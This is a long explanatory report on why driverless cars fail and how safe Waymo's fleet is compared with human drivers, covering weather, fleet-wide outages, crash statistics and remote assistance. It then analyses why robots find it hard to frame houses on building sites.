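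A side camera had recorded the woman's legs, but the software was no longer tracking a person there. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after this kind of crash. The sequence was extremely rare, so a training set could easily contain nothing like it. But a human driver who had just hit someone would want to know where that person was before moving.

### Rain, fog, snow and low light

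The same street can be easy at noon and hard at dusk or in a storm. The table shows how each condition affects each type of sensor.

| Condition | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and spray | Drops blur the lens, and wet roads reflect headlights | Drops weaken the pulse and return false points | Works in most rain, with a shorter range in downpours |
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | The pulse fades on the way out and on the way back | Hardly affected |
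| Snow | Hides lane markings and can cover the lens | Flakes return false points, and snowbanks no longer match the map | Works through falling snow, but wet snow on the cover can block it |
| Low sun | Glare washes out part of the image | Sunlight adds noise | Unaffected |
| Darkness | Images become noisy or blurred | Unaffected, because it supplies its own light | Unaffected |

Lidar can do worse than a camera in fog because its light has to travel to an object and back. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which about 5% of a beam of light gets through. If visibility is 100 meters, about 5% of the light from an object at that distance reaches a camera. A lidar pulse crosses the same fog twice, so only 5% of 5%, or about 0.25%, of its light survives.

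Radar is the sensor that still works in thick fog, because its waves are about four millimeters long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, and pass through easily. But it is also the sensor least able to identify what is ahead. At a distance of 100 meters, a radar that can only separate objects one degree apart will merge things within about 1.7 meters of each other, so it may register a pedestrian and the parked car next to them as a single object.

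Poor visibility is a particular concern for systems that rely on cameras. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's supervised driver assistance after four crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

A self-driving car can detect a hazard and still drive into it. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the event in San Antonio. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As a temporary remedy, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. That was not enough, and in May Waymo had to pause service in five cities.

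In a 2024 study in *Nature Communications*, Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding tried to measure how driving conditions affect crash risk. They compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated driving or driver assistance to about 35,000 crashes of ordinary cars, matching crashes in similar circumstances. In most situations the automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash. But their odds were 5.25 times those of human drivers at dawn and dusk, and 1.98 times when turning.

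The factor of 5.25 doesn't necessarily mean that self-driving cars are more dangerous than human drivers at dusk, because the study is based on crashes and has no data on how many miles each group drove at that time. If a fleet crashes one-fifth as often as people in daylight and equally often at dusk, dusk will account for a much larger share of the fleet's crashes than of the human ones. A comparison based on crashes alone can then produce a ratio of about five, even though the fleet is never more dangerous than a human driver.

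Dawn and dusk crashes are also a small part of the data, so the estimate is uncertain. Many of the automated cars were early ones with a safety driver. The study is a good reason to look for a weakness in changing light, but it does not establish that today's driverless taxis are five times as dangerous at dusk.

### Failures that strike a whole fleet

Human drivers make most of their mistakes independently, but a single fault can affect many self-driving cars at once because cars in a fleet share software, maps, wireless networks and support staff. For example, one software release put the school-bus bug in every driverless Waymo.

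On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, as the law requires, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and cars sat in intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

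An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each answer takes a minute. On average, about eight staff members are busy. If a power cut makes every car ask once every three minutes, the company needs more than 300, far more than it could reasonably employ for an ordinary day.

Each car had interpreted the dark traffic lights correctly. The failure came from a confirmation step that was sensible for one broken light but unworkable when hundreds were out. In response, Waymo gave the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross intersections with less delay.

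A breakdown in central systems can also strand cars even when nothing unusual happens on the road, as it did with Baidu's taxis in Wuhan and the Cruise cars that lost contact with their operations center. Such events barely affect crash rates per mile, since a stationary car rarely injures anyone. A city may still care more about them than about the average crash rate, especially if an ambulance has to get through.

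### Which explanation fits which failure

Rarity cannot explain repeated failures in common situations, so the table records how common each situation is as well as what the car detected.

| Failure | Did the car detect what mattered? | Is the situation common? | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes | Sometimes | Yes | Missing understanding |
| School buses | Yes, in the 2025 cases | Yes | Missing understanding, after a software bug |
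| Officer hidden from view | Yes, at first | Fairly | Missing understanding |
| Highway traffic break | Probably | No | Both |
| Cruise dragging | Only briefly | No | Both |
| Reversing away from a grass fire | Unclear | No | Rare events |
| Flooded road | Yes | In some cities | Neither |
| Child in Santa Monica | As soon as visible | Yes | Neither, unless the car should have slowed earlier |
| San Francisco power cut | Yes | No | Neither |
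| Uber crash in Tempe | Yes | Yes | Neither |

The failures on this list support the rare-event view less than its supporters would expect. Only the grass fire fits it clearly, and the repeated failures with lanes and buses count against it. But the list is biased. A company is more likely to issue a recall for a recurring fault than for a strange event that happens once, so the recall files contain few one-off events. Many of those events may end with the car stopping safely and a remote worker resolving the problem, which leaves no public record.

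There is better evidence that the cars lacked understanding, though in several of these cases the narrower cause was that the software prioritized the wrong goal. Waymo's cars drove past school buses to avoid blocking them, and may have entered closed lanes to avoid another hazard. Uber's car delayed braking to avoid a false alarm. The flooded-road case may be another example, since the car slowed for the water but kept going.

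Engineers can correct a priority once they know about it, as Waymo did for school buses in November 2025. But they have not managed to make the corrections for school buses or closed lanes hold in slightly different cases. Human drivers rarely need a second correction, because they know that the cones protect workers and the stop arm protects children.

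## How safe driverless cars are now, and how much human help they use

Waymo's driverless cars injure people far less often per mile than human drivers do in the same cities, but they still make the kinds of mistakes that lead to recalls. The evidence is strong for injuries on city streets but weak for deaths, and Waymo's comparison excludes freeways.

### How Waymo compares its cars with people

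Waymo has analyzed 271.3 million rider-only miles, driven through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It takes the data on its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The crash rate of human drivers in the same area, called the human benchmark, is harder to calculate. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the cars run, and include only passenger vehicles on surface streets. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo that hits someone after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but its rate would look twice as high if it were compared with one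 crash per 200 miles.

The researchers also adjust for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so the recorded number has to rise by about 47% to include them. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or inflated airbags. The researchers also weight the benchmark toward the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense districts usually have more crashes per mile.

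Waymo publishes the percentage reduction in crashes and the number avoided, which together give the number expected of human drivers and the number Waymo had. For example, if 55 avoided crashes are a 94.8% reduction, human drivers would have had 58 crashes and Waymo had three.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
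| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The correction for unreported crashes matters less than critics might suspect. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74%.

### How much could be luck

Three serious crashes are few enough that a fleet with a higher underlying crash rate could have had only three by luck. Crash counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, so if a fleet averages μ crashes over some distance, the chance of exactly k is about e^−μ · μ^k / k!.

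A fleet that averaged 8.8 crashes would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and one that averaged 0.62 would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. Comparing these averages with the 58 expected crashes gives a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of about 85% to 99%. The same calculation for all injury crashes gives 79% to 85%.

The interval accounts only for random variation, not for serious crashes still to be confirmed. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report, and lists it as "unknown" until then. If five more crashes were confirmed as serious, the reduction would fall to 86%.

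Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because it has driven too few miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven.

Waymo's three serious crashes include any fatal ones, so it has had between zero and three confirmed fatal crashes. If it has had none, its fatal crash rate is very probably at least 38% below that of human drivers. If it has had three, its true rate could be anywhere from 90% lower to 46% higher. The improvement would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if there were no more than one fatal crash. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock give as the minimum for a fleet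 with no deaths.

Waymo's simulations provide some indirect evidence about fatal crashes. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the company ran these simulations itself. They also cover only crashes that human drivers caused, so they cannot include fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

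### Are the cars getting safer?

*What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, 2026) reports, with caveats, that Waymo's safety record is improving. Waymo's headline figures can't confirm this because they combine every mile since the service began. Subtracting the previous release's figures (Waymo, 2026) from the latest ones isolates the newest quarter.

| | Through March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
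|---|---|---|
| Miles | 220 million | 51 million |
| Injury crashes expected from human drivers | about 862 | about 162 |
| Waymo's injury crashes | about 155 | about 28 |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Human benchmark per million miles | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Reduction | 82% | 83% |

Waymo's crash rate fell by about a fifth, but the human benchmark fell almost as much, probably because more of the new miles were in places where people crash less. The cars were therefore about as safe relative to human drivers as before. The drop in Waymo's rate is also small enough to be due to chance. Because Waymo rounds its percentages, its crash rate for the quarter could be anywhere from 80% to 85% below the human benchmark.

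Waymo's serious crash rate may have improved. In February, when its cars had driven a total of 127 million miles, Waymo reported 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about three. The March and June releases also imply three. If these estimates are right, Waymo added 144 million miles without another confirmed serious crash, while human drivers would have had about 30 over that distance. However, even if the cars' true rate had never changed, there was about a one in ten chance that all three crashes would fall in the first 127 million miles. Some recent police reports may also be missing.

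Maintaining a constant reduction is still an achievement for a fleet that was expanding into new areas, but it doesn't look like the march of nines. Waymo's 82% reduction in crashes compared with human drivers is an improvement of less than one nine, and the company made no measurable progress toward the next nine in the newest quarter.

### An outside check

Teoh and colleagues did their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and used a different method from Waymo's. They started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents, from which they removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash.

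Counting all the remaining crashes would have been misleading, because driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contact. According to Waymo's own data, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour in 41% of its reported crashes. So the three researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

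Waymo had 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. That is a 68% reduction (confidence interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate, by 3% in the study and 4% in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). But the Austin figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, so the true rate could be anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

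The study is a useful check because outsiders decided which crashes to count. It is only partly independent because Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies the crash descriptions.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo chooses where its cars drive, so it may have chosen easy roads. It weights the benchmark by district to try to account for this, but the weighting also gives its researchers influence over the result. In San Francisco the weighted benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the Phoenix figure.

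The IIHS data from Teoh and colleagues give human crash rates for whole urban areas, without weighting them toward busy districts. The table applies the 32% correction for unreported crashes to those rates and compares them with Waymo's latest record.

| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's human benchmark | IIHS rate, corrected | Reduction using Waymo's benchmark | Reduction using the IIHS rate |
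|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 2.0 | 71% | 72% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.6 | 65% | 67% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.1 | 84% | 75% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.9 | 90% | 64% |

The two benchmarks nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ greatly in San Francisco, partly because the IIHS area includes Oakland and many suburbs. Waymo's local figure is probably fairer for a fleet that works mostly in the dense center, but the cars are safer by either benchmark, with a reduction of about two-thirds even under the wider one.

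Speed is harder to adjust for. In the IIHS sample, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Weighting by district doesn't fully account for which streets a car uses, and slow crashes injure fewer people, so the difference in roads could explain part of the reduction in serious injuries. Darkness probably biases the comparison against Waymo, since 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, and Waymo's researchers have found that driving late at night is riskier.

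The average driver is the right standard for judging whether replacing today's drivers would prevent injuries. Another objection is that this standard is low, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. To account for old cars, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving cars from 2018 to 2021. There is no equivalent comparison with sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

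Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, because fewer people can be hurt when one crashes. About half of the crashed Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty. But Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and the rate of crashes in which they inflated was 95% below the benchmark.

A passenger might prefer to count only miles with a rider. If Hubbard's 47.9% share of empty miles in California held everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a rider, still 66% below the benchmark. Human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares, so a like-for-like comparison with them would be more favorable to Waymo.

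Freeways accounted for 22% of human drivers' reported crashes in the IIHS data, but Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. Its low crash rate on city streets is therefore little help in judging the freeway service it suspended in November.

Crash rates also omit problems that don't end in a collision. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep encountering situations they aren't programmed to handle. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) reports that Los Angeles firefighters opened a taxi's door to check on a passenger who had only fallen asleep on the way home from a party. Waymo replies that its figures include crashes in which another driver hits one of its stopped cars. They don't include delayed ambulances or unnecessary emergency calls, and no public measure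 combines these problems with the injuries avoided.

### Tesla's record is too short to judge

None of these results applies to other companies' cars. IIHS notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate how often its competitors' cars crash. Tesla has since announced occasional totals, such as September's million miles without a monitor, but a crash rate would also require a count of the crashes in those miles, excluding any that happened with a monitor in the car who could intervene.

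Even with a perfect count, a million miles would be too few for a reliable comparison between Tesla's cars and human drivers. Human drivers in Austin have about 3.5 police-reported crashes in that distance. If Tesla's cars had three, their true crash rate could be anywhere from 82% below the human rate to two and a half times that rate. Crashes that cause serious injuries are rarer still, at about one every six million miles on Waymo's benchmark for Austin. Tesla would need to drive more driverless miles and publish its mileage regularly before anyone could say whether its taxis are safer than human drivers.

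### What remote staff can do

A driverless car that is unsure how to proceed can request remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere answer its questions or suggest a path. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how their remote assistance works, and their replies are the most detailed public account.

In a typical exchange described in Waymo's letter, a remote worker suggests a path around an obstacle, but the car's software detects a cyclist about to enter that path and waits. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room. The worker then suggests rejoining the lane, and the software carries out the maneuver. Workers also handle simpler requests, such as checking whether the car is clean or anyone is still inside.

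The worker never steers, and the car doesn't rely on the worker to prevent a collision. The table compares the companies. Its delay figures are one-way and come partly from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, but they can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | 150 from US centers, 250 from abroad |
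| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | No | 333 at worst |
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| Motional | No | 300 to staff, 80 back |
| Nuro | No | 200 |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140, 500 at worst |

Waymo says it has never used the creeping function outside training. Tesla allows its staff to take control only when a car is nearly stationary, mainly to move it out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

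Markey's office considers the delays a safety risk, citing research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 13 feet in that time. The companies reply that the software keeps driving while it waits for advice and will reject any that has become unsafe.

The second part of that reply is less convincing. Federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Software can reject bad advice only if it can detect the error, and Waymo's cars were already unreliable around school buses. Remote staff are therefore a weak safeguard in situations the software misinterprets, unless they get the answer right themselves.

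### How often the cars ask

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo calls the number a trade secret. It says only that requests per mile have fallen and that the car resolves the "vast majority" of them before anyone answers. Motional says unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and cause about 6% now, but the total number of interactions may not have fallen.

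Markey's letter to the companies cites a former Waymo remote operator who in 2021 described intervening about 30 times a day. Waymo had officially reported 21 disengagements, cases where the automated system gave up control, in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two numbers may count different things, and both are too old to describe the current fleet.

The number of remote workers limits how much human help the cars could have used. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides each week. That is one worker for every 43 cars. Each hour of a worker's time covered about 340 miles and 34 rides, so the average ride used at most 1.8 minutes of remote help.

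The ratio of staff to cars rules out constant supervision, but it is a poor guide to how often the cars request help. If each answer takes ten seconds and the staff are busy half the time, each person would handle 180 requests an hour, which works out to one request for every two miles the cars drive. If each answer takes two minutes, the same staff could handle only one request every 23 miles.

In an hour, one Waymo remote worker supports a distance that a taxi driver averaging 15 miles per hour would need almost 23 hours to cover. Waymo also employs many mechanics, cleaners and depot workers, but they don't do the driving. Karpathy told Patel that, in a sense, the companies had moved the person out of sight rather than removed them, but this is mostly wrong as a description of Waymo's labor.

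Karpathy's remark is more accurate about judgment. The companies still keep people available to help with scenes that are ambiguous to the software, and without them more cars would be stuck in the road until someone collected them. If the software could handle all driving, a fleet would still need dispatchers and cleaners, but not people to suggest paths around obstacles.

### Why a safer fleet can still drive into a closed lane

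Most of the injuries that Waymo avoids come from ordinary driving. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the same distance, and Waymo had 15. That difference is almost half of the total reduction. For single-vehicle crashes, the figures were 72 for human drivers and two for Waymo. A computer never drinks, texts or gets tired, so it can prevent many such crashes even if it can't interpret the cones a road crew has put out.

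Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. In the smaller IIHS sample, the Waymo was in front in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end collisions. Better driving decisions by the Waymo might prevent some of these, such as any in which it brakes when a person wouldn't, but the driver behind plays a large part in them.

Misread closures are too few to much affect an average dominated by intersections. Even if each of the 24 known entries into closed freeway lanes had injured someone, and Waymo had counted them, the reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to 80%. But if each had killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction in serious crashes would have fallen from 95% to 53%.

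The average is therefore good evidence of the risk to a passenger crossing Phoenix, but poor evidence of the risk to a worker behind cones on a freeway at night. California's freeway ban in November made a similar distinction.

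## Why framing a house on site is hard for a robot

Framing means assembling a building's load-bearing skeleton, which in houses is usually timber. A building site is an open environment, like a road, so framing is a useful second case for testing explanations of why self-driving cars took longer than expected. A framing robot has a harder job than a self-driving car because it has to lift, push and fit things that a car only has to avoid. But its mistakes are less serious, since a crew can repair nearly all of them.

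### How a crew frames one wall

Suppose a crew is framing a house's front wall, 16 feet long and 8 feet high, on a wooden floor deck. Horizontal timbers called plates will run along the top and bottom, with vertical studs between them.

The crew starts by marking the walls on the deck. Family Handyman's *wall framing tips for new construction* recommends chalking them at full size, then checking that the corners are square and the dimensions match the plans. According to Fine Homebuilding, the rim joist, the board around the edge of the floor, is often warped, so measuring from it would put the wall in the wrong place. The carpenter instead sights down to the corner of the foundation and accepts a bump in the sheathing, the panels that cover the frame. A robot could measure all these edges more precisely than a person, but it would still have to decide which one to measure from. The plans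 may also be out of date. If the owner moved a window last week, the new position may be recorded only in a pencil note.

Next, the crew stacks the top and bottom plates and marks them together. The plates must be exactly the same length "or the wall will never be square", according to ProTradeCraft's *How to Lay Out A Basic Wall*. The stud marks go at 15¼, 31¼ and 47¼ inches. Each stud is 1½ inches thick, so the third is centered at 48 inches, where two four-foot sheathing panels will meet. A machine could do this step easily if the plans were right.

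Sorting the lumber is much less predictable, because boards warp. A board has crook if it curves along its narrow edge, bow if it curves along its wide face, and twist if one corner lifts when the others lie flat. The Canadian grading rules in NLGA's *Glossary* (2023) divide warp into four classes, and the limits for each grade of lumber are based on these classes. The table gives the maximum warp in inches for a two-by-four.

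| Class of warp | Crook, 8-foot stud | Bow, 8-foot stud | Twist, 8-foot stud | Crook, 16-foot plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very light | 3/16 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Light | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Medium | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1½ |
| Heavy | 3/4 | 1½ | 1 | 2 |

Even light crook can make a wall uneven. If one stud curves outward by 3/8 inch and its neighbor curves inward by the same amount, the wall surface shifts by 3/4 inch over 16 inches. Carpenters therefore look along each board, turn all the crooks the same way, and cut the worst boards into short pieces. Boards can also have knots, or wood missing along an edge, so there may not be sound wood where a robot needs to grip or nail.

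The crew then separates the plates and fills the space between them with studs and the shorter pieces that frame doors and windows. Fine Homebuilding advises nailing these pieces together while the wall is flat on the deck. Where two panels meet on a stud, each has only 3/4 inch of wood to nail into. If that stud bows slightly, one panel may have nothing behind it at mid-height, so a worker pushes the stud straight before nailing. A nail may also hit a knot and bend, and the worker has to notice and pull it out.

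To square the wall, the crew measures both diagonals and pushes one corner until they match. If the top of this wall has shifted sideways by half an inch, the diagonals differ by about 2 × 16 × 0.5 / 17.9, or 0.9 inches. Once the diagonals match, the crew can add a second top plate and bracing or sheathing to hold the shape.

Several people tilt the wall upright and attach temporary braces to it. The wall weighs roughly 400 pounds with its sheathing on. A 20-mile-per-hour wind pushes on it with about 150 pounds of force, and a wind twice as fast pushes four times as hard. Rain makes the deck slick, and a brace staked into mud can slip.

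Finally, the crew joins the wall to the adjacent walls. JLC's *Framing Workbook* has builders raise the "through" walls first and nail the "butt" walls to their corners. Any earlier error in length, squareness or position appears as a gap or an overlap, and the crew must force the walls together, trim one, or add a thin piece of wood.

Each finished wall changes the workplace. It can block the route a robot used an hour earlier and hide the marks the robot used to find its position. The second floor may not have stairs yet. Plumbers may have stacked pipes where the next wall should go, and a carpenter may have installed a stud without telling anyone.

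Chen and Deng (2026) tried to solve the last of these problems in *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning*. Their software converts the design into a list of parts and records which must be installed before others. A vision-language model compares camera images with the design to identify missing parts, and fixed rules check its answer. The planner then considers only parts whose prerequisites are in place. If a person has added or removed something, the planner changes as few of the robots' assignments as possible.

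In a laboratory, the software was 97% accurate at identifying what had been installed on a 27-part timber wall. At that accuracy, a robot that checked the wall after adding each part would make about one mistake per wall. The study covered only deciding what to do next, not the physical work of fitting a warped stud.

### What handling, force and movement add

A self-driving car has to avoid touching anything except the road, and its tires respond fairly predictably. A framing robot has to control an arm with perhaps six joints, a gripper and several tools, and each board it picks up changes the arm's balance and reach.

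The force needed to straighten a stud is considerable. For a stud supported at both ends, the push at the middle is:

F = 48EIδ / L³

Here E is the stiffness of the wood, I depends on the shape of the board's cross-section, δ is the distance to push and L is the length. For an ordinary softwood two-by-four, removing a 3/4-inch bow takes roughly 60 pounds of force. Removing a 3/8-inch crook takes about 170 pounds because the board is much stiffer in that direction. This is why carpenters turn crooked studs instead of straightening them. Many lightweight robot arms can lift less than 30 pounds.

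A stronger arm could push hard enough, but it would need to sense how hard it was pushing, as carpenters do when they feel resistance and adjust. If a stiff arm is programmed to move a stud to an exact position and the plate is slightly out of place, the arm keeps pushing until something bends or splits.

Fitting building parts together can be awkward even in simulation. *Robust Task and Motion Planning for Long-Horizon Architectural Construction Planning* (2020) simulated how a crane and a mobile robot might assemble the 376 parts of the BUGA Wood Pavilion, a timber structure spanning 30 meters. Every part was shrunk to 80% of its true size so that the software would not have trouble placing it between its neighbors. For the real pavilion, robots made the parts, but two people and a crane assembled them in 10 days.

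Moving around the site adds errors. A factory arm is bolted to the floor, but a site robot has to work out its position after every move. If its base tilts by one degree, a tool six feet away is off by about 1¼ inches, nearly the thickness of a stud. *Holistic Construction Automation with Modular Robots* (2024) describes an arm that corrects for errors in the position of its mobile base. But the robot also has to reach its workplace, and machines on wheels or tracks struggle with rough ground, stairs and clutter, according to *Towards Autonomous Bricklaying Using Boston Dynamics Spot* (2026).

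A robot on a building site does have one large advantage over a car, because it can usually stop while it plans its next move. A planner too slow for driving may therefore be fast enough to choose the next stud. The main exceptions are when stopping is dangerous, such as when the robot is holding up an unbraced wall.

### How reliable a framing robot would have to be

An example with invented numbers shows the value of being able to stop and correct mistakes. Suppose framing a house takes 20,000 operations, such as cutting a board, placing a stud or driving a nail, and a worker needs five minutes to fix each one that fails.

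| Success per operation | Failures per house | Time to fix them |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,000 | 167 hours |
| 99% | 200 | 17 hours |
| 99.9% | 20 | 1.7 hours |
| 99.99% | 2 | 10 minutes |

A robot that succeeds at 99% of its operations might already be useful. If each operation takes ten seconds, the house needs 56 hours of machine time plus 17 hours of repairs, so one worker could in principle keep about four robots going. At 99.9%, the same worker could look after about 34, not far from Waymo's 43 cars per remote worker. But the construction worker would have to be on site to make repairs by hand, so the robots would need to be close together.

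A carpenter can pull out a nail that a robot has driven badly, so framing robots could start paid work at much lower reliability than driverless cars need, since a crash can't be undone. Each further tenfold cut in the robots' errors would save less time than the one before.

The calculation assumes that someone notices each failure immediately. If a robot with 99% success overlooked one failure in 20, each house would have ten hidden defects. Pulling a nail takes minutes before the wallboard goes on but much longer afterward. Some failures also can't be undone. Dropping a wall on a worker is as serious as a car crash, so the robot's safety functions need to be much more reliable than its nailing.

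### What machines already do on building sites

Japanese contractors developed many of the early construction robots. Shimizu, Takenaka and others invested in them in the late 1970s and 1980s because they feared a labor shortage, according to *Development Needs and Critical Challenges in the Application of Construction Automation* (Wang, 2019). Their machines moved materials, placed and finished concrete, and sprayed fireproofing, among other jobs. Most were designed for a single task, and they generally failed to make construction faster or cheaper. Workers typically had to move each machine, set it up and finish the places it couldn't reach, which used up much of the time it saved.

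Bricklaying machines have had similar limits. SAM100 (Semi-Automated Mason), an American machine, put mortar on bricks and placed them along a wall. In 2015 it laid about 800 to 1,200 bricks a day, compared with 300 to 500 for a mason. Masons still had to set up the work, lay the corners and clean off excess mortar.

Hadrian X, from the Australian company FBR, lays larger blocks from a long boom on a truck and uses adhesive instead of mortar. In a 2018 test, it laid the walls of a three-bedroom house in under three days. It needs room for a truck beside the house, and people still build everything except the block walls. Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot could reach more places. In the 2026 bricklaying study, it carried bricks from a supply area and placed them according to a digital design, but this was only a proof of concept.

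Layout printers already do part of a framing crew's work. Cadalyst's *Robots are Coming to a Construction Site Near You!* describes Dusty Robotics' FieldPrinter, which prints the positions of walls on a floor from a digital drawing, replacing tape measures and chalk lines. The printer works on flat surfaces and depends on a good drawing. Dusty's staff often help customers reduce the drawing to what the builders need. Rob Leicht, an architectural engineer at Penn State, told Cadalyst that construction still relies heavily on paper and that digital models often lack the detail a robot needs.

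Hilti's Jaibot drills holes in ceilings for pipes, ducts and cables. It spares workers the tiring overhead drilling, but they still move it around the building and install what hangs from the ceiling. On solar farms, a machine built by the Italian manufacturer Orteco with the contractor Mortenson carries up to 100 steel piles and sets them down where they are needed. Mortenson says this frees up to 80% of the workers who would normally mark the positions and deliver the piles.

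Of these machines, excavators are the most advanced at working without an operator. Built Robotics sells a kit that turns an ordinary excavator into a trench-digging robot. The contractor Black & Veatch tried it on 1,000-foot trenches, then on 5,000-foot ones, before using it throughout a project. The company chose trenching on solar farms because it happens away from other critical work. The machine stays inside a virtual boundary, and physical barriers, warning lights, emergency stops and cameras provide further protection.

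Bedrock Robotics, which former Waymo engineers helped found in 2024, has gone further by working alongside other equipment without barriers. *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026) reported in August that Bedrock's excavators were digging with empty cabs for the contractors Sundt and Zachry. According to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026), the paid work began in mid-August, and a third project is under way in Texas. Bedrock says it can install its sensors and computer on an existing excavator within a day.

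A site manager sets the plan, and the software works out the excavator's movements. Every scoop changes the ground, so the software has to keep updating its picture of the site. If a person comes too close, the excavator stops until the area is clear. One of Bedrock's customers has not yet tested the excavator on trenches, which need a more exact shape than a large open excavation.

Bedrock's chief executive, Boris Sofman, aims to have at least 100 machines in commercial operation by 2027, according to *Heavy equipment retrofits set to outpace custom hardware* (O'Shei, 2026). Bedrock Robotics' web page *Advanced Autonomy for the Built World* cites "tens of thousands of hours in the field". Since the paid work without operators began only in August, most of those hours were probably supervised. To judge the machines, a contractor would need to know how much earth they move, how often they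 stop and what each job costs. *Autonomous equipment tech firm Gravis Robotics raises $200M* (Thibault, 2026) describes a Swiss competitor with a similar kit for heavy machinery.

*New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reports that small, adaptable machines doing repetitive tasks have had the most success, though large excavators are beginning to change that. Most of the successful machines work from coordinates in a digital plan and handle either uniform objects, such as bricks and piles, or material that doesn't need an exact fit. An excavator that leaves a few inches of soil behind can take another scoop. People do the awkward parts, such as setting up, finishing corners and coordinating with other trades.

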